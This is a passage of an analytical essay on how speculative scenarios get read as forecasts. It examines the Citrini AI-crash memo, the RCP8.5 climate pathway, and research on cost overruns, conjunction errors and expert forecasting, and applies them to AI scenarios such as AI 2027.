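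Flight objected that output can't rise while demand collapses, because the national accounts count every sale as somebody's spending. This is a good argument against the phrase "Ghost GDP", but a weaker one against the plot, in which output rises while companies invest their profits in AI, then falls from early 2027. Flight also claimed that a lasting slump would require near-total replacement of labour and no response from government. In the memo, nearly nine in ten people in the labour force still have work, and the government does respond, though slowly.

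The memo reaches a crisis with less automation than Flight thought necessary because the people and companies that AI hurts are in debt. Krugman, who also rejected Citrini's economics, accepted that AI could cause a recession if those it hurt had borrowed heavily, since they would have to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but did not discuss the software loans and mortgages that fill the second half of the memo. A good first test of the scenario would be to find out how much of this debt depends on white-collar pay and software subscriptions.

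Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported partial support for Citrini. The investor Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it, thinks a similar pause began in Britain and the United States in the early 1970s. The comparison supports Citrini's claim that workers may not share in the gains. But the economy grew throughout the original pause, so the comparison does not support a crash.

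Van Geelen later described a limit on AI investment that the memo had ruled out. Citrini had argued that falling demand would not slow this investment, because companies would pay for it out of savings on staff. In an October podcast interview reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, he said that nearly all new money for AI infrastructure now came from selling shares or borrowing, and that it could dry up if the mood of the market turned. Kotlikoff (2026) reported in *The Market’s Tanking. Time to Rationally Panic?* that the S&P 500 fell by 12% between 6 October and 20 November. The memo's imaginary market also peaked in October 2026, but the causes differ. Kotlikoff blamed a bursting AI bubble, whereas in the memo the companies that supply AI thrive while the rest of the economy fails.

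### What the authors owned

NDTV Profit reported that Citrini Research was not betting on a fall in the shares of any company the memo named. The article gives no source for this and doesn't cover van Geelen's personal investments. The firm manages no outside money. Its model portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and two Taiwanese chip companies, and van Geelen said it was "definitely not allocated for a financial crisis".

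Shah's investment firm, Lotus Technology Management, held short positions in some of the companies, according to NDTV Profit's report on his television interview. His quoted words are more general. Speaking on Tuesday in Asia, after Monday's falls, he said Lotus had "a set of shorts out" against businesses it expected AI to disrupt and owned a lot of semiconductor shares. The reports don't name the companies, give the size of the positions or show whether Lotus took any profit on Monday. Both Shah and van Geelen said the size of the reaction surprised them.

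The memo does not disclose anyone's investment positions, as analysts at investment banks must. Its only hint of them is an acknowledgement that thanks "Alap Shah of LOTUS", without explaining that Lotus is an investment firm. Shah also runs Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant, and would profit if agents like those in the memo became popular. For this reason, eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* suggested that he could be accused of "talking his book", or promoting his own investments.

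Diario Financiero also criticised van Geelen for a lack of openness. It noted that a January filing listed his company as a shareholder in RoboStrategy, a robotics and AI fund, and that people who didn't pay for Citrini's research couldn't see this. The stake was small, at 50,000 shares, and owning a robotics fund would be an odd way to profit from an AI panic. Shah's short positions matter much more. But looking only for bets against companies would miss other relevant holdings, because the memo also names winners. In its scenario, Nvidia posts record revenues, and Taiwan and South Korea do very well. Both authors' firms favoured chip companies, and on Tuesday the largest Asian chipmakers rose to record highs.

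One author stood to gain if shares in at least some of the companies he helped to describe fell, and readers learned this only after the shares had fallen. None of this shows that anyone wrote the memo to move prices.

### Exploration, marketing or advocacy

Citrini says in the preface that its "sole intent" was to model a neglected scenario. This is partly fair, because most discussion of AI and share prices had assumed that success for AI companies would be good for the market, and the memo explores what happens if it isn't. But the memo tells a single story, with one answer to each question, so it works as a what-if study and not as a map of several futures. Michael Bloch showed how much those answers mattered in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026), a reply that copies the memo's format and date but puts unemployment in June 2028 at 3.1%.

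The memo was also good marketing, whatever its authors intended. Citrini charges $128 a month for its research, and potential customers were contacting van Geelen by the end of Monday. He said he wouldn't have made the piece free if he had expected it to move shares, which suggests he hadn't planned a publicity stunt on this scale. Still, the memo advertises the firm's foresight in a future that nobody can check. Its fictional Citrini of 2028 recalls having corrected the consensus in January 2027 and spotted early signs of trouble among borrowers.

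The memo is weaker as advocacy. Van Geelen said afterwards that he wanted to start a conversation "to prevent anything like what's described", a second purpose beyond the "sole intent" stated in the preface. In the memo, Citrini praises the government for considering payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but it also gives the objections from left and right and endorses no bill. Shah went further on Tuesday by urging governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI. The memo helped win him an audience for that proposal, but anyone who read it on Sunday would have come away with a warning about their investments and no clear idea of what to ask a politician for.

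### The War of the Worlds comparison

Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast in October 1938 as if CBS were reporting a Martian invasion. By his account, thousands of Americans panicked, although the programme occasionally told listeners it was a drama. He thought listeners in 1938 were already frightened by economic trouble and approaching war, and readers in 2026 by tariffs and Iran.

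The comparison is fair about the mood and about how people can miss a label. A listener who tuned in late could miss the announcement, much as someone who saw only Invezz's headline could miss the preface. But it is unfair about what the audience believed, because listeners who fled their homes thought Martians had landed, while no investor thought unemployment was already 10.2%. Krugman also accepted that Citrini might be right about how disruptive AI will be, whereas the Martian invasion was entirely fictional.

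Traders also had a reason to act that Welles's listeners lacked. A trader who thought the memo was nonsense but expected others to take it seriously could still sell DoorDash shares on Monday morning and buy them back later at a lower price. A clearer label would not have stopped him, because he was acting on what he expected others to do.

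## RCP8.5: a climate scenario that came to be read as a forecast

Climate researchers have been dealing with people who mistake scenarios for forecasts much longer than anyone writing about AI has. Their best-known case is RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions that modellers published in 2011 as the top of a range. Over the next decade, many scientists, journalists and officials treated it as where the world was heading. In April 2026, the committee that designs emissions scenarios for climate models declared emissions that high implausible, and Donald Trump took this as a confession.

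RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100 relative to pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. For comparison, the planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre.

### Four pathways and no probabilities

Climate models take a lot of computing time to run, and research groups can compare their results only if they use the same inputs. To provide these inputs, a group of modellers reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria, and settled on four levels of extra heating: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. They spaced the levels about two watts apart so that the models would produce distinguishable climates. They chose an even number of levels so that the set would have no obvious middle.

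Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), who developed RCP8.5, called it a "baseline", meaning a scenario without climate policy. It assumes that population grows fast, incomes in poorer countries grow slowly, and coal use rises about fivefold by 2100. It has more heating than roughly nine in ten published baselines. That doesn't mean it has a one-in-ten chance of happening, because modellers choose which scenarios to publish, and the published ones aren't a random sample of possible futures.

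The modellers did not assign a likelihood to any of the four pathways. This was already the custom at the IPCC, which published 40 scenarios in its 2000 emissions report and named none as most likely. In that report, the IPCC recommended using scenarios for complex systems that are "inherently unpredictable" or poorly understood.

### The dispute in Nature

The climatologist Stephen Schneider thought this custom was a mistake. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Nature, 2001), he argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC later summarized the reasoning on his side, which was that if experts won't supply probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling biases in judgement.

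Specialists soon did much the same. In July 2001, climate modellers who wanted the odds of different amounts of warming gave equal weight to 35 of the IPCC's scenarios, because the IPCC had declined to rank them. Equal weighting is not neutral, because the odds depend on how the scenario writers happened to divide up the future. If a set has eight scenarios in a high-growth family and two in a low-growth one, weighting the scenarios equally gives high growth an 80% chance, while weighting the families equally gives it 50%.

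In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, a reply in Nature, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the IPCC's scenario report. They argued that future emissions depend on choices people haven't yet made, and that experts dispute even the models and the numbers that go into them. A probability would then suggest knowledge that nobody has. It would also be odd to give one to a government, whose own decisions affect the outcome.

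This is a strong objection to giving one probability to a whole future. It is much weaker against conditional probabilities, because the driver wants to know her chance of crashing if she brakes and if she doesn't. An expert could have estimated how likely a fivefold rise in coal use was if governments adopted no climate policy. That estimate would have been contestable, but it would have warned users about the assumption that later caused problems.

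### How a baseline became "business as usual"

"Business as usual" is a natural paraphrase of "baseline", but it has two meanings. It can mean what would happen if governments adopted no climate policies, or what will happen if things go on as they are. These outcomes were similar when few countries had climate policies, but they diverged as more governments adopted them and wind and solar power became cheap.

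Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable share of recent climate impact studies used RCP8.5. He noted that people often called it "business as usual", which suggested that it was the likely outcome without a concerted effort to cut emissions.

Some scientists defended the phrase. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wrote in 2021 that people had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place, and that this "remains 100% accurate". It was accurate in the first sense, but by 2021 a world without climate policies was no longer usual.

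Researchers could also choose RCP8.5 for a practical reason, without thinking it likely or wanting to frighten anyone. Its strong warming stands out from natural weather variability, so a team with limited computing time gets a clear result from fewer model runs. Such a study can be sound, and the harm comes when the researchers or a journalist summarise it as what will happen by 2100.

The label also distorted estimates of what climate policy achieves. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* puts warming under RCP8.5 at about 5°C. Against that baseline, a policy that holds warming to 2°C prevents 3°C of warming, but if the world is really heading for 3°C, the same policy prevents only 1°C. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, quoted in Revkin's *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*, complains that the US National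 Climate Assessments measured the benefits of action by comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5. Different teams built those two pathways using different models and different assumptions about population and technology, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of policy.

### The critics and the defence

The best-known criticism is *Emissions* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020), a comment in Nature. Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy.

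The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie had been making a harsher case. Pielke writes that tens of thousands of papers used the extreme scenarios, that a similar number of headlines amplified them, and that governments built them into regulation. Liebreich counts 105,000 papers in Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5 and guesses that perhaps most use it inappropriately. The count doesn't support the guess, because a paper may mention RCP8.5 to criticise it or use it openly as a worst case.

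Other scientists thought the critics were making too much of a label. On RealClimate (2020), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt suggested grading the complaint by how much rewriting it would require, from changing a sentence or two to redoing every paper from scratch. If the only result was that people stopped writing "business as usual", he was happy with that but found it "just not very substantive". This underrates the label, because the sentence or two that would change may be all that a minister's adviser reads.

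The most direct defence of the scenario itself came from Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 total, and calculated that RCP8.5 was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They concluded that it was useful for studying average outcomes as well as risks, and that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it."

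Cumulative emissions are a sensible measure, because they largely determine how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. But pathways that end far apart differ little at first. If emissions start at the same level and grow by 1.5% a year on one pathway and 0.5% on another, the cumulative totals differ by about 7% after 15 years and about 71% after 95. Fifteen years of agreement is therefore weak evidence about 2100, just as AI 2027's accurate predictions for 2025 are weak evidence for its later takeoff. Newer pathways with less heating, including one that reaches 4.5 watts, also match recent emissions much better than the updated version of RCP8.5 does.

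Schwalm and colleagues also made a better argument, that climate models leave out some of the carbon that warming forests and soils may release. If those releases are large, the air could hold as much carbon dioxide as in RCP8.5 even if people emit less. This makes RCP8.5 a reasonable test for the middle of the century, the period for which they defended it, but it doesn't make a fivefold rise in coal use any more likely.

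### Retirement in 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest scenarios, which will be inputs to the climate models used for the IPCC's next assessment. The team writes that emissions as high as in the updated RCP8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. It also found many of the old low pathways out of date because emissions have not fallen as those pathways required.

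The team again gives no probabilities for its seven new scenarios, arguing that such estimates need subjective choices that the research community doesn't share. But it says far more about likelihood than the modellers of 2011 did. It defines a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of happening, and expects people to judge the scenarios at the edges of the range less likely than those in the middle.

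| Scenario | What it assumes | What the team says about reading it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies and clean technology stalls | "As high as plausible", and not business as usual |
| Medium | Policies in force in 2025 continue, with no new ones | Not the "most likely" scenario |
| Very Low | Emissions fall as fast as technology and politics plausibly allow | "As low as plausible" |

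The warnings directly address the old confusion between scenarios and forecasts, but they leave users who want a best guess without one. The team expects the scenarios to produce between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C of warming by 2100. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the modellers' own consortium, IAMC, says warming could still exceed 4°C because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond, so retiring an emissions pathway does not rule out the temperatures people associated with it.

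Scientists disagree about why RCP8.5 is now considered implausible. Andrew King, a co-author of the new paper, attributes the scenario's retirement to climate action, not failed modelling (Cockerill, 2026, *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario*). Liebreich calls the claim that RCP8.5 is "no longer" plausible a fig leaf, since he thinks it was implausible from the start. Pielke agrees, and in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (2026) he points to a 1995 paper by Jesse Ausubel showing that the carbon intensity of energy had been falling since 1900 without any climate policy. That is good evidence that the scenario's coal boom always required a break with history, though policy may then have widened the gap between the scenario and actual emissions. Nobody can rerun the century without climate policy, so people who warned of RCP8.5 can always claim that the world avoided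 it by acting on their warnings.

Pielke goes too far when he writes that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures", because their chance of happening is negligible but not zero. Trump went much further, posting "GOOD RIDDANCE" on 17 May and writing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong, as Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario* reports. In *Factcheck*, published by the climate publication Carbon Brief, McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) call his claims false. The committee that retired the pathway isn't part of the IPCC, and RCP8.5 was never a projection of what would happen, though scientists who had called it business as usual had made it easy to mistake for one. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, used the retirement in *RCP8.5* to argue that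 the pathway had "misinformed" numerous costly climate rules.

The same misreading has already begun with the new scenarios. On 22 September 2026 the New York Times published an article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Zeke Hausfather, co-author of the 2020 comment, that called them "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once* (2026), Pielke rightly objected that climate scientists had issued no forecasts. He also treats the article as part of an effort to bring RCP8.5 back, which is less plausible because Hausfather did so much to retire it.

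### The International Energy Agency's labels

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, names its scenarios after what they assume. Its *Net Zero by 2050* (2021) is prescriptive because it starts with the target in its title and works back to the steps that would reach it. The IEA also publishes scenarios based on policies that governments have adopted or announced. In 2019 it renamed the main one from "New Policies" to "Stated Policies".

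Given its title, few readers will take the net zero pathway for a forecast, but they can still overlook that its findings are conditional. The IEA's best-known finding from it, that the world needs no new oil and gas fields, holds only if demand falls as the pathway requires.

Readers have been much quicker to treat the policy-based scenarios as forecasts. A brief from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group, kept the labels "current policies" and "pledged policies" on its chart but called the two lines "projections" that suggest "a more plausible path". That description is fair as a comparison with RCP8.5. The Breakthrough Institute's *A 3C World Is Now "Business as Usual"* used the IEA's 2019 outlook and a UN report to argue that business as usual now meant about 3°C of warming. Hausfather wrote that piece about a month before he and Peters criticised how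 people used the same phrase for RCP8.5.

He had applied the label "business as usual" to a likelier scenario based on existing policy, but that scenario assumes governments will adopt no new policies, which is rarely true. Readers also drew a political conclusion from the piece. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complains that the founder of the Breakthrough Institute relied on it in a Wall Street Journal article that dismissed the need for rapid cuts in emissions. The label had exaggerated the danger when people applied it to RCP8.5, and Mann thinks it now understated the danger.

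### What carries over to AI

Authors who publish scenarios without probabilities, as the UK government and the Centre for Future Generations did with their AI scenarios, should expect users to supply their own. Users of climate scenarios inferred probabilities from a label, and the British health planners who kept only three of five scenarios in effect gave the other two a probability of zero. A team can still say which of its scenarios are less likely without giving numbers, as the team behind the new climate scenarios did.

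RCP8.5 was a legitimate stress test, but people came to use it as a baseline, and fast AI scenarios are easy to misuse in the same way. A government can reasonably ask whether its safety rules would survive a sudden takeoff. If it then estimates the benefit of those rules by assuming the takeoff would happen without them, it repeats the error of comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5 to measure the benefit of climate policy. Anthropic's near-parity future and the race ending of AI 2027 could both easily be used this way.

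If no AI disaster comes, people who warned of one will also be able to say that it was prevented because the world heeded their warnings. The dispute between King and Liebreich suggests that this claim will be hard to settle afterwards, especially if nobody wrote down in advance how likely the disaster was without a change of policy.

But much of the research on RCP8.5 is still useful. A simulation of that pathway passes through 2°C and 3°C of warming on its way to 5°C, so researchers can still use it to study what happens at those temperatures, whenever the world reaches them. If an AI scenario's premises fail, little of its later plot can be reused, because no model comparable to the physics linking warming to its effects links the capability of AI systems to what governments and companies will do with them.

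AI scenarios can be corrected more quickly than RCP8.5 was. Readers in 2011 could not wait until 2100 to check it. Critics had questioned its plausibility in print by 2017, but the committee did not drop it until nine years later. AI 2027 graded its first year of predictions within ten months of publication and changed its timelines several times in the following year.

The example of RCP8.5 is not a reason to ignore the most extreme scenario in every set. RCP8.5 required a roughly century-long decline in carbon intensity to nearly stop, whereas the fast AI scenarios mostly extend or steepen recent trends, though these are only a few years old and may not last. Even the fastest scenario in an AI set can be too slow, as forecasters' expectations for 2025 suggested about the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios.

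## Does mixing forecasting with persuasion reduce accuracy?

These cases can't show whether persuasion makes forecasts worse, because nobody wrote a second version of AI 2027 or the Citrini memo with no audience in mind. Persuasion could do harm in four ways. Authors may choose a striking story to tell, and they may skew the estimates in it. Readers may think a detailed story is more likely than it is. People who believe a forecast may also act on it and change the outcome, which makes its accuracy hard to judge.

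The best evidence concerns readers, who tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are, whatever the author intended. Evidence that authors skew their forecasts to win approval is fairly strong for railway and bridge projects but thin for AI scenarios. It is plausible that stories about an AI race encourage racing, but those who claim this offer little evidence.

### Which story gets told

An author can produce a slanted story without trying to persuade anyone. Soon after AI 2027 came out, a reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen. It had left such shocks out because each was less likely than not, even if at least one was likely to happen. Lifland described the same distortion in a story built from monthly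 best guesses.

Shocks of this kind mostly slow AI down, so progress is faster in a scenario that omits them. That is one reason the authors' median dates were later than the year in their title. A campaigner who wanted to alarm people would also omit these shocks, so readers can't tell the motive from the text alone.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that human-level AI is near, guesses that *AI 2027*'s authors started from a nightmare and tried to make it vivid. Their account of the race ending contradicts this, since they say they wrote forward one period at a time without a fixed conclusion. His other complaint is better founded. *AI 2027* described no rival scenarios with different premises and gave no estimate of how likely such scenarios were, so readers had nothing to compare the story with.

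Selective attention can also mislead the public about what forecasters expect, even when every author is honest. Suppose twenty forecasters each publish a sincere date for the same milestone, one for every year from 2027 to 2046, so half of them expect it by 2036. If newspapers and politicians repeat only the most dramatic forecast, the public hears 2027.

This example is invented, and it doesn't show that AI 2027 became famous because it was extreme. AI 2027 had a gifted writer and a lead author with a good record, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. But to judge whether persuasion harms accuracy, we have to consider which forecasts persuade people, as well as how each author arrived at a number.

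### Shading the numbers

Transport planning offers much better data on whether people who want approval produce biased estimates. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. They used the forecast made at the time of the decision to build, or the closest one available, and adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of projects, and across all projects they averaged 28% above forecast.

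| Type of project | Average overrun |
|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% |
| Roads | 20.4% |

If forecasters were simply uncertain, they should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors found that underestimates were more common, and that chance could not plausibly explain the difference. They also reasoned that if inexperience or poor methods were to blame, the errors should shrink as planners learned, but the pattern held in different historical periods. They conclude in the abstract that error cannot explain the underestimates and that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying".

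Project promoters reply that early estimates are bound to be rough. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that politicians still base their decisions on these estimates, and that roughness wouldn't explain why the errors tend to go in one direction. Promoters also reply that projects change. The Blue Line, a light rail line in Los Angeles, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences after planners had costed the original design, so the finished line was arguably a different project. The researchers respond that promoters often leave out safety and environmental work at first, because a cheaper project is more likely to win approval, and add it gradually later.

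The three researchers are more cautious in the body of the paper than in the abstract, and write there that they don't claim "final proof" that lying is the main cause. Martin Wachs had earlier found deliberate deception in a small number of urban rail projects, and they say the next step would be to ask a large number of forecasters about their intentions. They also speculate about why cost estimates are more accurate for roads. American states receive most highway money by formula, whereas rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often have to win a vote, so their promoters have more reason to make them look cheap. This would fit the idea that persuasion causes the bias, but the costs of railways and tunnels may simply be harder to estimate.

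Cost overruns can also occur without deceit. Suppose every proposed project will cost $100 million, and half of the honest estimators say $80 million while the other half say $120 million. If the government builds only the projects with the $80 million estimates, every finished project overruns by 25%. Flyvbjerg's sample consists of projects that somebody decided to build, so some of the overrun could come from this selection effect. The size of the effect depends on how much a low estimate improves a project's chance of being built, and we can't infer that from the overall pattern of overruns.

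The transport study shows that estimates used to win approval were biased in the direction that helped their promoters, but not how many of those promoters knew. Applying this finding to AI requires looking at each scenario separately, because the incentives differ. Anthropic's prediction of a 12-to-24-month American lead is the closest parallel, since the company gave legislators an estimate of what a policy it would benefit from would achieve, without explaining how it reached the figure. AI 2027 was written by people who had a cause but no product to sell.

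Detecting a bias takes a large number of forecasts. Flyvbjerg had 258 projects with known outcomes, but only a handful of AI scenarios can be checked against events so far, and their errors aren't all in the same direction. AI 2027 predicted faster progress through 2025 than actually occurred, while forecasters thought even the fastest of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios might be too slow on one benchmark.

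### Why detailed stories seem likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

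An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every world with both is also a world with a suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of very high answers) was 0.47% for both together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone. In a second pair of questions, they put a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

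Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction error. They suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. An invasion of Poland would very probably have led to a diplomatic break, and that high probability raised the estimate for both events together.

One objection is that people may read the shorter statement as "a suspension without an invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay that applies the result to futurists, answers that each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read it that way. A harder objection is that forecasters who saw only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, and might sensibly have raised their estimate if they had. On this view, the group with the shorter statement made the mistake, because it overlooked an obvious way for relations to collapse.

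Another of the experiments is less open to this objection. The researchers asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Every student saw both statements, so none had extra information, yet 58% chose the longer one. The error rate fell to 29% when the second half of the statement referred to a different man, which removed the link between age and heart attacks.

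Both effects probably operate on readers of AI scenarios. Someone who had never considered that spies might steal a model's weights learns about a real possibility from AI 2027 and may be right to worry more. Someone who already knew about it may worry more only because the story moves so naturally from the theft to an arms race. An observer could not tell these two readers apart. An experimenter could begin to separate the effects by giving one group the full scenario and another a plain list of the same events, then asking both for the probability of the outcome. If the full scenario raised estimates more, the difference would come from the storytelling.

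The Istanbul study is also limited as a guide to AI scenarios because the forecasters read one sentence about the following year, and all their estimates were below 1%. People who spend an hour reading a scenario, with boxed warnings and an online debate about it, may be affected more or less strongly. It is well established that people, including professionals, can judge an outcome with a plausible cause more likely than the outcome alone, but any estimate of the size of this effect on readers of AI scenarios is an inference.

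The two psychologists also describe a bias that affects plans. People overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps will all succeed, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely failures will happen. Readers of AI 2040: Plan A may therefore find each year of the deal reasonable and still underestimate how often such a deal would collapse, because no single way of collapsing seems likely. This counts against testing a policy by writing a story in which it works, unless someone separately estimates the combined chance of failure.

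Marcus applies the same psychology to AI 2027, but his arithmetic errs in the other direction. He assumes the story depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance. Multiplying them gives about four chances in a hundred billion, and he concludes that the chance of AI replacing humanity as described is indistinguishable from zero. But the conditions aren't independent, since a company that had automated AI research would be more likely to make several of the other breakthroughs. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed also makes 5% look low for at least the early conditions.

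Even with a correct probability for that exact story, readers would know little about the overall danger. If there were a hundred different ways for people to lose control of AI, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 10%. Readers who overrate one vivid story and critics who dismiss the outcome because that story is unlikely both make the mistake of judging the outcome by a single route to it.

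### Experts who work through scenarios

Detail may mislead authors as much as it misleads their readers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this as part of his research for the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which followed experts' predictions for almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that Tetlock usually offered three possible outcomes, for example that economic growth would fall below 1.75%, land between 1.75% and 3.25%, or exceed 3.25%. Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10.

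In one set of experiments, Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios of how different political futures might come about, such as the break-up of Canada, and then to judge their probabilities. Planners often recommend such exercises to counter narrow thinking. The experts did consider more possibilities, but they did not become more accurate. They often raised the probability of each possibility without lowering the others enough, so the total came to more than one. The experts with the most flexible style of thinking, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

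Probabilities that add up to more than one always reduce accuracy under the usual scoring rule, the Brier score. It adds up the squared gaps between each probability and what happened, counted as 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Suppose an expert has worked through three scenarios and now gives them 60%, 50% and 40%, which adds up to 150%. Taking a third of the 50-point excess from each leaves about 43%, 33% and 23%.

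| Outcome that occurs | Score for 60%, 50%, 40% | Score after removing the excess |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The corrected forecast scores better whichever outcome occurs, and the expert needs no new information about the world to make the correction. The example is invented, but the result holds whenever exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the forecast probabilities add up to more than one, and the correction leaves no probability below zero.

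Nobody in Tetlock's exercises was trying to persuade anyone, so they are evidence that working through scenarios can distort judgement without persuasion, but they don't directly measure what persuasion adds. The experts who took part also considered several futures. Someone who reads all five of the British government's AI scenarios is in a similar position and may come away thinking each is rather likely. Someone who reads only AI 2027 gives extra weight to one future, and can't spot the error by noticing that their probabilities add up to more than 100%.

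Scenario work doesn't always have this result. Tetlock and others later ran a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that less than an hour of training improved participants' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the organisers taught forecasters either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario lessons covered best and worst cases, drivers and assumptions, but also the rule that the probabilities of all the options must total 100%.

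The 6% to 11% figure doesn't isolate the effect of scenario training. Tournament forecasters also answer questions that will be scored within months, which is very different from writing a story about 2028 or 2040. Still, the contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that people can imagine several futures without losing accuracy if they also have to divide a fixed total of probability among them.

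### Forecasts that change what happens

A government's behaviour, unlike a planet's position, can depend on what people predict about it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes the outcome more likely. Suppose two governments would each prefer to develop AI slowly, but each will race if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will. Both put that chance at 35%, so neither races. Then a respected group forecasts a race, officials on both sides raise their estimates to 45%, and both start racing.

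The group's forecast of a race now looks accurate, although there would have been no race without it. A warning can look wrong because people heeded it. A Brier score doesn't distinguish these cases from ordinary success and failure. Forecasts that state a condition, such as neither government changing its policy, are easier to interpret, but only when the condition holds.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, criticised AI 2027 soon after its publication. In the Reboot interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that experts who emphasise their forecasting credentials make a future seem inevitable, even if they say in a footnote that they hope to avoid it. She wanted its authors to point out where people could still change the outcome. A friend who works on AI safety had told her the scenario was depressing, and she worried that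 it would leave people panicked or discouraged.

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than trying to get a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang found this sensible, but thought he probably underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and recommendations together.

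The AI Futures Project published two posts in 2025, *What you can do about AI 2027* and *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, but its full plan appeared fifteen months after the scenario. By then, J. D. Vance had read AI 2027 and was citing China as a reason to doubt that America could pause. Kokotajlo's two claims are also hard to reconcile, because if the scenario could start a useful public conversation, it could start a harmful one too.

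Marcus goes further than Huang and claims that AI 2027 is speeding up the race its authors want to slow. He thinks it is free marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that human-level AI is imminent. He also thinks its plot about conflict between the United States and China adds to the fears of hawks in both countries, who then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. He wishes AI 2027 had discussed international cooperation on safety research, which he proposed in 2017.

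He measures neither effect, and the technology industry's promotion of a race with China is an obvious rival explanation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have promoted the idea for years. About three months before AI 2027 appeared, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, addressed an advertisement to President Trump that declared "America Must Win the AI War." Officials who believed in a race by the summer of 2025 had heard about it from people with far larger budgets than the AI Futures Project, so the scenario's contribution is very hard to isolate.

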